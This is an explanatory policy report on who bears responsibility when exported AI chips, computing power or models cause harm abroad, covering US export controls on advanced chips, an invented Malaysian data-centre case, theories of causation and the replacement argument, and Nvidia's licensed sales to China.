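# Who is responsible for what exported AI does: the duties of exporters and importers

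## What is exported, and who stands in the chain

Artificial intelligence crosses borders in several forms. A country can import the chips on which AI models run, or its companies can rent computing time on chips that stay abroad. They can also download a trained model, pay for access to one over the internet, or buy a camera or medical scanner with a model already inside. The seller, the buyer and the people whom the system affects may be subject to three different bodies of law. When exported AI does harm in another country, responsibility could fall on the company that sold it, the state that permitted the sale, the company or state that received it, whoever used it, or nobody.

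States have long required permission for exports with both civilian and military uses, and in October 2022 the United States extended such controls to advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that its aim was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance.

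In an invented case, a US company designs an AI chip, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A data-centre operator in Malaysia buys several thousand of the chips, already mounted in servers, and rents out time on them. One tenant, a company with a Chinese parent, uses them to train a model that searches camera footage for faces. The chips never enter China. A year later, a security agency uses the model to decide whom to detain, and some of the people it detains have done nothing wrong.

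As the US tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared able to rent them in a neighbouring country.

### Five kinds of export

Sellers of chips and servers give up possession of them permanently. The chip designer may still supply driver software, repairs and the next generation of hardware, and can refuse all of these to a customer it distrusts, but it does not ordinarily see what runs on a chip it has sold. The exporting state keeps more control, at least in law, because US export rules continue to apply to a controlled item wherever it goes.

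Computing power can be rented to a customer abroad without shipping anything. The customer sends in code and data and gets back results or a trained model. The provider keeps the machines, meters their use and can cut a customer off the same day. It knows who pays the bill, but perhaps not who is behind the payer or what the computation is for. For years, providers had the firmest practical control of any exporter but some of the lightest legal duties. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts BIS's advice that providers of computing capacity fell outside its rules because they ship nothing to the user. In November 2026 a US rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), began to require licences where data centres supply large volumes of computing to companies with Chinese parents. The Malaysian operator in the example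 both imports chips and exports computing power.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model. A developer that hands over a copy still has its contract and licence terms, which may forbid surveillance or military use. To enforce them, it has to learn of a breach and then find a court that will act on it. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it has no reliable list of who holds them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the US included a control on the export of certain weights in a January 2025 rule, never enforced that rule, and removed the control in November 2026.

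When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's own servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, refuse it, change the model or close the account. The developer cannot take back an answer already given, and a customer that resells access can hide who is making the requests.

Finished products are harder to generalise about. A car or camera that depends on its maker for updates or an online service remains partly under the maker's control, while one that works alone is as far beyond that control as an exported chip. But a chip designer can truthfully say that it did not know what its chip would compute, whereas the maker of a face-recognition camera chose the purpose at the design stage and will find it much harder to claim that it did not foresee the use.

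The invented case involves three exports in sequence: the chip, the rented computing power, and the model, which reaches the agency either as bare weights or inside a product. The harm comes from the model, while the US chip controls apply to the chip.

### The actors, in order

| Actor | In the example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The US company | What the chip can do, and which customers to supply |
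| Foundry | The factory in Taiwan | Whose designs to make |
| Server maker | The company that mounts the chips in servers | Who gets complete machines |
| Exporting state | The United States | Whether a sale needs permission, and on what terms |
| Intermediary | A distributor that resells the servers | Which buyer to deliver to, and what to declare |
| Importing state | Malaysia | What may enter, and what data centres must disclose |
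| Data-centre operator | The Malaysian company | Which tenants to accept, and when to cut them off |
| Tenant | The company with the Chinese parent | What to train, and who may have it |
| End user | The security agency | Whom to detain |

The United States is listed as the exporting state, even though the chip leaves from Taiwan, because Washington claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. That rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. Under the test for advanced chips that BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* set out in January 2025, an item falls under US rules if it meets one condition about the product and another about the destination. BIS has since rescinded most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* but kept the worldwide reach of the destination condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting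 GPU Remote Access* (2026). Taiwan also has authority over what leaves its ports.

Very few companies stand at the top of the chain. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for top-end AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips and pays others to make, assemble, test and package them. Its main manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of AI chips and depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for its most specialised machines. Business relationships in the rest of the network are much harder to trace, because companies keep their suppliers' names secret and one firm may have hundreds of suppliers.

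A government that wants to regulate the trade will find it easiest to put obligations on the handful of well-known firms at the top of the chain. But it is the operator and the tenant who know what a chip is doing, and they are several sales away, usually in another country.

### The vocabulary of export control

BIS applies the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which a licence permits a particular transaction. Officials normally refuse an application that they review under a presumption of denial, but the applicant has a real chance under case-by-case review.

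In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from the first attitude to the second for customers in China, subject to conditions, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The same rule kept the presumption of denial for companies outside China that have a Chinese parent. The result is a strange one for the tenant in the example. Had it tried to buy H200s for delivery in Malaysia, it would have faced a worse presumption than a buyer in China. That it needed a licence at all follows from a test of ownership, which looks past the address of a company to the headquarters of its ultimate parent. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test covers subsidiaries wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. (D:5 is the list of countries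 under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so sending a file can count. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a re-export as a shipment of an item under US rules from one foreign country to another. The chip's first journey, from Taiwan to Malaysia, therefore counts as a re-export, although in ordinary speech the word means sending on goods that have already been exported once.

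An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, even if the servers stay where they are. If the Malaysian operator first uses its chips for weather forecasts and later turns the chips over to the tenant, that change of use can itself require permission under the November 2026 rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

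A company in the United States makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, for instance when a chip designer in California shows restricted design files to an engineer on a temporary visa. The law treats this as an export to the engineer's country of nationality, even though nothing leaves the United States. Permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

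The end use of an exported item is the purpose it finally serves, and the end user is the person or body that finally uses it. The end user in the Malaysian case is hard to identify, because the operator possesses the chips, the tenant decides what they compute, and the agency uses only the resulting model and may not know where it was trained. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this problem. An applicant for a licence under its case-by-case policy must list "remote end users" with ties to any of eight places, including China and Russia, so a customer who only rents chips can appear in the application, but an agency that acquires a model a year later would not.

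### Measuring a chip

US rules decide which chips to control largely by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist mostly of this arithmetic. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits.

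Nvidia gives the H200's peak speed as about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, excluding a shortcut for data with many zeros. Data sheets count multiplications and additions separately, so this figure already includes the factor of 2, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP stays the same. The formula includes bit length so that a maker cannot lower the score by quoting speed at a different precision.

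The original threshold for control was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a separate limit on memory speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip that the US had previously let Nvidia sell to China. TPP measures only capacity, so a chip scores 15,800 whether it is used to search scans for tumours or crowds for faces.

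### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for AI are often answering different questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of these questions, borrowing from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

An actor is responsible in the causal sense if it helped cause an outcome, even if it was not the main cause. In the Malaysian case, the designer, the foundry, the operator and the tenant could all be responsible in this sense.

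On Porter and colleagues' account, an actor is to blame for an outcome only if it caused it, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a moral duty or of a standard of care that others could expect. A designer that sold to a reputable Malaysian company may not have been able to foresee the outcome unless it knew who the tenants would be.

The conditions for legal liability vary with the branch of law. For negligence in common-law countries, the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused harm of a kind that the duty covers.

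Finally, there is the duty to prevent, which comes with a role and can exist before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues say such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. In the chip trade, a duty on the designer to prevent every misuse of every chip it ever sold is not achievable, but a duty to check its direct customers is. A duty on the operator to inspect what its tenants compute may be achievable, but it could conflict with a promise to keep their data confidential.

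The four senses are loosely connected. In this scheme, causation is necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability, and breaching a legal duty does not settle whether someone is liable. It fits export law imperfectly, because Porter and colleagues hold that liability arises only once harm has occurred. An exporter that ships a controlled chip without the required licence has broken the EAR even if nobody is hurt. Conversely, an exporter with every licence in order may have helped to cause a wrongful detention and owe the detainee nothing under those rules, which exist to protect the national security and foreign policy of the United States. Porter and colleagues also set aside the law that governs public bodies, so their account of liability does not cover the two states in the chain.

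This report uses two labels for the most common answers. "Export causality" is the claim that an exporter shares responsibility for a later harm because its export helped cause it. "Import stewardship" is the duty of an importing firm or state to control what it receives and how it is used. Neither is an established term in law or philosophy.

The two claims start from different senses of "responsible". Defenders of export causality start from causation and argue for blame or liability, so they also have to show that other conditions are met, above all what the exporter knew and could have done. Import stewardship starts from a duty, but it is hard to say who imposed that duty and who could enforce it against a Malaysian company, or against Malaysia. Both claims can be true at once. Neither the designer nor the operator detained anyone, but the operator's carelessness does not excuse a designer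 that ignored warnings about its buyer.

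## When an export counts as a cause of later harm

Defenders of export causality can put their argument in a few lines. Applied to the chip designer in the Malaysian case, it runs like this:

1. The export of the chips contributed to the wrongful detentions.
2. The designer could have foreseen harm of this kind.
3. The designer could have refused the sale, or attached conditions to it, at reasonable cost.
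4. So the designer shares responsibility for the detentions.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since someone can accept it and still think the security agency deserves nearly all of the blame. The argument rests on the unstated premise that a company ought to prevent foreseeable harm to strangers when it can do so with little sacrifice. A company that thinks its only duty is to obey the law will reject this premise, though few people would accept the same excuse from a locksmith who sold tools to an obvious burglar. Most sellers dispute one of the numbered premises instead.

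### Whether the chips contributed

Common-law courts usually divide causation into two questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. They decide whether the defendant's act was a cause of the harm in fact, and then whether it was close enough to the harm to count in law. The dominant test for the first question is the "but-for" test, under which an act is a cause if the victim would not have suffered the same harm without it.

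Suppose that the tenant could not have found enough computing power anywhere else. Without the chips there would have been no model, and without the model the agency would not have picked out these people, so the export passes the but-for test. Now suppose that a data centre in Thailand had enough idle chips from a rival designer and would have rented them to the tenant. The tenant would have trained its model there, and the agency would still have detained people. Under the but-for test, the export to Malaysia now seems to have caused nothing, even though the events in Malaysia are the same in both cases.

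In lawyers' standard example of how the but-for test fails, two people start separate fires, either of which would have burned down a house, and the fires join and destroy it. Neither fire was necessary, so the test implies that neither person burned the house down, which courts refuse to accept.

The best-known alternative is the NESS test, which Richard Wright proposed in a 1985 article, building on work by Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, an act is a cause of a harm if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, even if another set would also have been enough. Each fire, together with dry timber and oxygen, was enough to burn the house, and the timber and oxygen would not have been enough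 without a fire, so both fires are causes.

In the Malaysian case, the set includes the chips, the tenant's engineers, the footage they trained on and the agency's decision to act on the results. Without the chips, the rest is not enough. The export is therefore a cause, regardless of any idle capacity in Thailand. The Thai data centre is like a second fire that reaches a house after the first has burned it down. In such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold only the person who started the first fire liable.

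A defender of the but-for test can try to rescue it by describing the harm more exactly, so that courts ask whether the harm would have happened when, where and how it did. This may matter more for AI than for fires, because if a developer trains the same kind of model twice, on different machines and at different times, the two models are likely to make somewhat different mistakes. A model trained in Thailand might have led the agency to detain a different group of innocent people. A man whom the agency did detain could then argue that he would have been at home but for the export, even though the agency would have detained just as many people without it. But if lawyers describe a harm finely enough, almost everything becomes a cause of it.

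NESS is also very inclusive, since the set contains the Dutch company that made the chip factory's machines and the electricity supplier. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), describes how Hart and Honoré tried to use everyday distinctions to separate causes from merely necessary conditions. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports two of their principles, abnormality and choice. Roughly, people treat departures from the normal course of events, and other people's free choices, as causes. A sale that went ahead over the objections of the designer's compliance staff therefore looks much more like a cause than an ordinary sale of identical chips to an ordinary data centre, which looks like part of the background.

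Anyone who sued would also have to prove all this. In an old American case, a barge captain drowned after a tug bumped his barge, which had no life preserver on board. The court could not know whether anyone would have thrown one in time or far enough. A detainee has a worse problem. To pass the but-for test, he would have to show which machines trained the model and that the tenant could not have gone elsewhere, but the operator and the tenant hold the records he would need, and he has probably never heard of either.

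### When a later free act breaks the chain

A defendant whose act was a cause in fact may still escape liability because someone else's free act came afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this requires the later actor to be a responsible adult who acts voluntarily, without coercion, and for motives that the defendant did not supply. The later actor must also be seriously at fault, which usually means causing the harm on purpose and sometimes recklessly, but carelessness is not enough.

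The tenant acted freely when it trained the model, but training a model to search footage is not in itself a serious wrong. The tenant's act therefore probably does not break the chain of causation, unless the tenant knew what the agency intended. Whether the agency's act breaks the chain depends on the officers' state of mind.

| Variation on the case | But-for test | NESS test | Does a later free act break the chain? |
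|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant had nowhere else to go, and officers carelessly trusted a wrong match | Cause | Cause | No |
| A rival's chips stood idle in Thailand, and officers carelessly trusted a wrong match | Not a cause | Cause | No |
| The tenant had nowhere else to go, and officers knowingly detained innocent people | Cause | Cause | Yes |
| A rival's chips stood idle in Thailand, and officers knowingly detained innocent people | Not a cause | Cause | Yes |

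The rule therefore protects the designer most when the end user behaves worst. This has some merit, because a court looking for someone to punish or to make pay will naturally turn to the deliberate wrongdoer. But a detainee may have no realistic way to sue a foreign security agency, and then the rule leaves him with nobody to sue.

As a moral claim the rule is weaker still. If a seller can see perfectly well what a buyer will freely choose to do, the buyer's freedom does not make the sale innocent. The common law itself concedes part of this, because it treats no harm as too remote if the defendant intended it. Legislatures can also impose a duty to guard against later wrongdoers. Export licensing is a duty of that kind: the US restricts chips because of what other people may freely decide to do with them. (Complicity, which is responsibility for helping another to commit a wrong, has rules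 of its own.)

### Foreseeable harm and the Finch case

A chip designer can hardly ever foresee a particular detention, but the second premise requires only that it could foresee harm of that kind. For that, it matters whether one looks at a single sale or the whole business. If a designer has 500 data-centre customers, each with a 1% chance of serving an abusive agency, it can truthfully say of any one customer that abuse is very unlikely. Yet it should expect about five such cases overall, and if the chances are independent, the probability of none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but any company that sells general-purpose equipment on a large scale is in roughly this position. It has good reason to check all its customers, though no particular reason to refuse any one of them. US export rules use a stricter standard, knowledge, which requires the exporter to be aware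 that a fact is true or highly probable.

In *R (on the application of Finch)* (2024), the UK Supreme Court had to decide how certain a later use must be. A developer wanted to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. The law required an assessment of the project's direct and indirect effects on the environment before the county council could give permission. The council accepted an assessment that covered only the greenhouse gases released at the site. The court held, by three to two, that the assessment also had to cover the emissions from burning the oil, wherever in the world that happened.

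The majority relied on both sides' agreement that somebody would inevitably refine and burn the oil if the project went ahead, and that an established method existed for estimating the emissions. Refining did not break the causal connection, because it changed neither the basic nature of the oil nor its intended use. A lower court had worried that the same reasoning would force a steelworks to count the emissions of every car and aircraft that contained its steel. The majority disagreed, because steel has many possible uses, manufacturers turn it into a different kind of object, and a planner might reasonably conclude that the eventual emissions cannot be meaningfully estimated.

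A general-purpose chip is much more like steel than oil. Its sale guarantees only that someone will compute something with it and that it will use electricity. A licensing official could estimate fairly well how much electricity 100,000 chips will use, but could only guess how many wrongful detentions they will lead to. The comparison with oil is closer when a developer delivers a face-search model to a security agency, because everyone knows the agency will search for faces. But burning oil always releases carbon dioxide, whereas only some face searches lead to the wrong person being detained. The reasoning in *Finch* extends to exports whose normal use inevitably causes harm, and few AI products fit that description.

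The council's duty in *Finch* was also limited. It had to find out about the emissions before it decided, but it could still approve the wells, and nobody became liable for the warming. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch*, the majority said that one cannot identify a cause or an effect without understanding the purpose of the question. An official considering what a decision may lead to has reason to take a wider view of its effects than a court awarding damages. So an opponent of chip exports could use *Finch* to argue, at most, that the licensing state must examine a chip's predictable foreign uses before it approves a sale.

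One of the dissenting judge's objections would not apply to such a duty. Lord Sales thought it wrong for a local planning authority to act on its own view of emissions elsewhere, which central government deals with as national policy. But a national government already issues chip licences. His other objection, that effects "of the project" do not naturally include what happens so far downstream, applies to chips at least as strongly.

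### "If we do not sell, someone else will"

A seller can accept all the points above and still argue that refusing the sale would have changed nothing. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and notes that people had earlier used it to defend selling arms to apartheid South Africa.

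The philosopher Jonathan Glover had those South African sales in mind when he published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" in 1975 (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). He observed that the excuse could be used for almost any act, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or police torturer. But he also thought it hard to answer, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences, and he distinguished the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none.

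Glover answers the claim that one person's contribution makes very little difference with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl, reasoning that nobody will notice the loss of one bean. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility. He contrasts such cases with elections, where a candidate either wins or loses and a surplus vote doesn't change the result.

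A country's computing power mostly builds up through small contributions, as the harm does in Glover's bean example. If an exporter supplies a tenth of the chips that run a surveillance system, then under Glover's principle it causes a tenth of the harm, even if nobody could detect what any single shipment added. The election model, which involves a threshold, fits better when a developer needs a minimum number of chips to train a model at all.

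The claim that refusing to sell makes no difference is harder to answer. People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover thinks this reply fails. Fully described, the question is "what if everyone made the sale whenever an equally good rival would otherwise make it?", and the answer is again that nothing would change. He finds side effects more promising. A scientist who turns down work on chemical weapons can do something useful instead, and the refusal may influence colleagues. Some effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people lose faith in a currency, they buy less of it, and then others lose faith too. A refusal by the leading chip designer might change what other suppliers think is acceptable. But Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family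 and no other job offer may influence nobody by refusing.

Christensen adds that the excuse has to rest on what the seller knew before the sale, and that the seller must have checked whether others could supply the same weapons. Suppose a seller has evidence that no other supplier can match its offer, sells anyway, and learns afterwards that a rival could have. The sale made no difference, but the seller had every reason to think it would. Christensen also thinks the presumption should be against the seller of weapons, because buyers usually choose a supplier that is better or cheaper than the others, and they want weapons for their effect on other people. The point about how buyers choose suppliers applies equally to chips, but most people who buy computing power have no wish to hurt anyone.

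There is also evidence that buyers switch suppliers less easily than the slogan implies. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions the assumption that countries cut off from US arms will quickly find them elsewhere, because many factors affect whether changing suppliers is worthwhile. Chip buyers have a similar problem because their engineers have spent years writing software for one company's hardware.

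### Counting the net addition

The replacement argument is partly about quantities. Suppose that a company sells 100,000 chips to customers in a country, and that if it had refused, a rival would have supplied 40% of them. The net addition is what the customers have because of the sale and would otherwise have lacked:

net addition = chips sold × (1 − share replaced) = 100,000 × (1 − 0.4) = 60,000

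The other 40,000 chips would have arrived from someone else anyway, but that 40% is hard to establish. If the rival's chips are only half as powerful, 40,000 of them replace just 20,000 of the seller's, and the net addition rises to the equivalent of 80,000. If the rival already sells every chip it can make, it can't produce more when the seller refuses, so customers who turn to it take chips from other buyers. When those buyers are in the same country, the sale gives the country the full 100,000 extra chips. Delay also matters, because a rival that needs a year to deliver leaves its customers without 40,000 chips for that year. An extra seller may also push down prices, as Christensen notes for arms, so that customers buy more in total.

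In *Finch*, the UK Supreme Court cites a United Nations finding that each barrel of oil left in the ground in one region means 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels burned worldwide in the long run, because production elsewhere would replace the rest. The majority still treated the burning of all the project's oil as an effect of the project.

Net addition cannot be the measure of who took part in a harm, because it can be zero even for the company that made the sale. Suppose two companies are each able and willing to supply all 100,000 chips, and the first makes the sale. It says, correctly, that the second would otherwise have made it, and the second could have said the same if it had sold first. Each company's net addition is zero, yet 100,000 chips have arrived. NESS handles the case better. Under it, the first company is a cause because the customers used its chips while the second company's stayed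 in a warehouse.

Whether stopping a sale would make any difference does matter for deciding what to do. A government considering a ban wants to know what it would achieve, because a ban that changes nothing costs the seller money and protects nobody. A seller that has established beforehand that its refusal would change nothing also has a weaker reason to refuse than one that hasn't. But it still profits from the victims' bad position, which Christensen thinks may be wrongful exploitation even if the victims end up no worse off. Refusal also may not have been its only alternative, since it might have sold with conditions that a rival would not attach.

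British politicians have defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia as a way to limit the harm the buyer does. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* treats this as a potentially powerful argument, under which such sales could even be laudable. The argument works only if the seller keeps some influence over the buyer after the sale and uses it. A company that rents out computing power has this influence throughout the rental, but one that sells chips mostly loses it once they ship.

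### Nvidia's licensed sales to China

Nvidia's sales to China are the largest test of the replacement argument so far, partly because the US and Chinese governments have both interfered with them. The first chip involved was the H20, which Nvidia had built to stay within earlier US limits. In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for it. That summer the US agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. The large orders never came, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

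President Trump then said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the January 2026 rule on case-by-case review followed. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to customers in the US and could not reduce the supply available to Americans. The buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips. The US government collected a 25% tariff when the chips entered the US on their way from Taiwan to China.

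The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The US government cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World under the title *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

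In August 2026 Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter. It ended up receiving $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. This was about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast. A 25% tariff on the full $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million for the US government, but Nvidia has not said how much of that revenue came from H200s.

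The number of chips is less certain. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits the figure for the internet companies reasonably well. It cannot also have paid for the chips in Hong Kong, which would cost $18 billion at the same price.

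On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Even before that, China had largely refused deliveries, according to a CSET researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse are not training any models, so most of what the US approved has not yet contributed to any use in mainland China, good or bad.

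Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that if American companies stayed out of China, their Chinese competitors would benefit. This is the replacement argument with a spiral added. Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia place their orders at home, the extra revenue pays for better Chinese chips, and replacement becomes easier every year. Kessler made a related case when he said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Critics wanted to starve Chinese laboratories of computing power and so preserve the American lead, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes their position. Their case requires replacement to be slow. (Both sides were arguing about the interests of the United States. Whether anyone in China or elsewhere would suffer from the use of the chips hardly came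 into it.)

The evidence on replacement is mixed but mostly favours the critics, at least for the next year or two. Kessler himself told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate is old, but it is a third of the number of H200s later held in Hong Kong. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei's Ascend 950, with 2027 as the target, but other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that when the US restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He would have had little reason to say that if his engineers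 could simply switch to domestic chips.

Beijing held back imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors, so it evidently believes these can eventually replace American ones. This supports Huang's argument but also weakens his remedy, because American sales can keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips only if the Chinese government lets them buy.

The calculation is also difficult to apply to Nvidia because a Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 may instead rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore, many of them also Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. When the rented chips are Nvidia's, the "someone else" who would have supplied the customer is partly Nvidia itself, and Nvidia can't excuse a sale on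 the grounds that the customer would otherwise have used chips it sold elsewhere.

### What refusal would have cost

The third premise of the argument for export causality is about cost, and estimates of the cost to Nvidia vary widely. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rules on remote access could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress replied that the rules would not affect total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the company's advanced chips.

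If Kress is right, buyers can be replaced too, and when Nvidia turns one customer away, another will buy. A seller with a queue of customers loses very little by refusing a doubtful one, and Nvidia in 2026 is a very clear example. A small server distributor with one large client could fairly say that refusing that client would ruin it. It is more reasonable to ask the distributor to attach conditions to the sale, such as a right to know who the client's tenants are.

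The US government could have attached such conditions more easily than anyone, since Nvidia needed its permission. Of the conditions in the January 2026 policy, the cap on volume and the protection of domestic supply benefited American customers, and the tariff gave the government a quarter of the value of each eligible chip. Only the screening of buyers and remote users could have kept a chip away from an abusive agency. A state that licenses a sale, speeds it up and collects a share of the price contributes to what follows in the same sense as the seller, and the US government had less to lose than Nvidia by refusing.

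## What the exporter must know about its customers

Many licence requirements in the EAR apply only if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or user. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so an exporter cannot escape by saying that it was never quite certain. The regulations don't give a number for "high", but a 1% chance is plainly not enough. A designer with 500 data-centre customers can therefore be almost certain that a few of them will serve an abusive agency and still, under US export law, not know this about any particular customer.

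A rule that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to ask about their customers. The EAR address this by allowing BIS to infer awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or its deliberate avoidance of learning more. If a sales manager tells a data centre not to share its tenant list, BIS can therefore hold that against the company. BIS also gives exporters a list of red flags, which are signs that a deal is not what it appears to be. For example, the buyer may be evasive about what the goods are for, order equipment that makes no sense for its business, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. An exporter that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping.

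Without a red flag, though, BIS's guidance has long allowed exporters to rely on what their customers tell them. The operator in the Malaysian case could have told the designer that it would rent to businesses across South-East Asia, and the designer could have shipped the chips without asking which businesses. BIS began moving away from this position for advanced chips in January 2025 and largely abandoned it in November 2026.

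### Letters, foundries and megawatts

BIS can settle what a company knows by sending it an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that named items, users or destinations require a licence. The requirement then applies regardless of what the company would have found out for itself. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before it published rules for everyone. Letters are fast but bind only their recipients, so a competitor can keep selling until BIS writes to it too. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS can also use this power for chips that it thinks are too likely to end up in a restricted data-centre use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

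A foundry may depend on a chip's designer to learn what the chip is for, and a designer that is secretly working for a blacklisted company will not tell the foundry. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for foundries and for the companies that package and test finished chips. A foundry must now presume that certain advanced logic chips (chips that compute, as opposed to memory) are controlled data-centre chips. It can drop the presumption if the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status with the US government or, in some cases, if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company attests to what the finished chip can do.

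An ordinary exporter can assume that a deal is innocent until it notices something odd, but a foundry has to assume that it isn't until somebody shows otherwise. In November 2026 BIS made that presumption harder to overcome by barring foundries from relying on some attestations if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country under stricter US controls. Holland & Knight note that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot obtain "authorized" status, so those without approval face immediate disruption. The burden evidently extends beyond designers that BIS suspects of working for China.

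BIS at first relied on advice to exporters about data centres. In May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the *AI Diffusion Rule*, it also published guidance for exporters of AI chips. BIS warned that they could need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the guidance also suggested that exporters look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A seller can find out fairly easily how much electricity a building draws, but it is much harder to find out what a model will be used for, especially as a tenant with a military customer has good reason to misdescribe its work.

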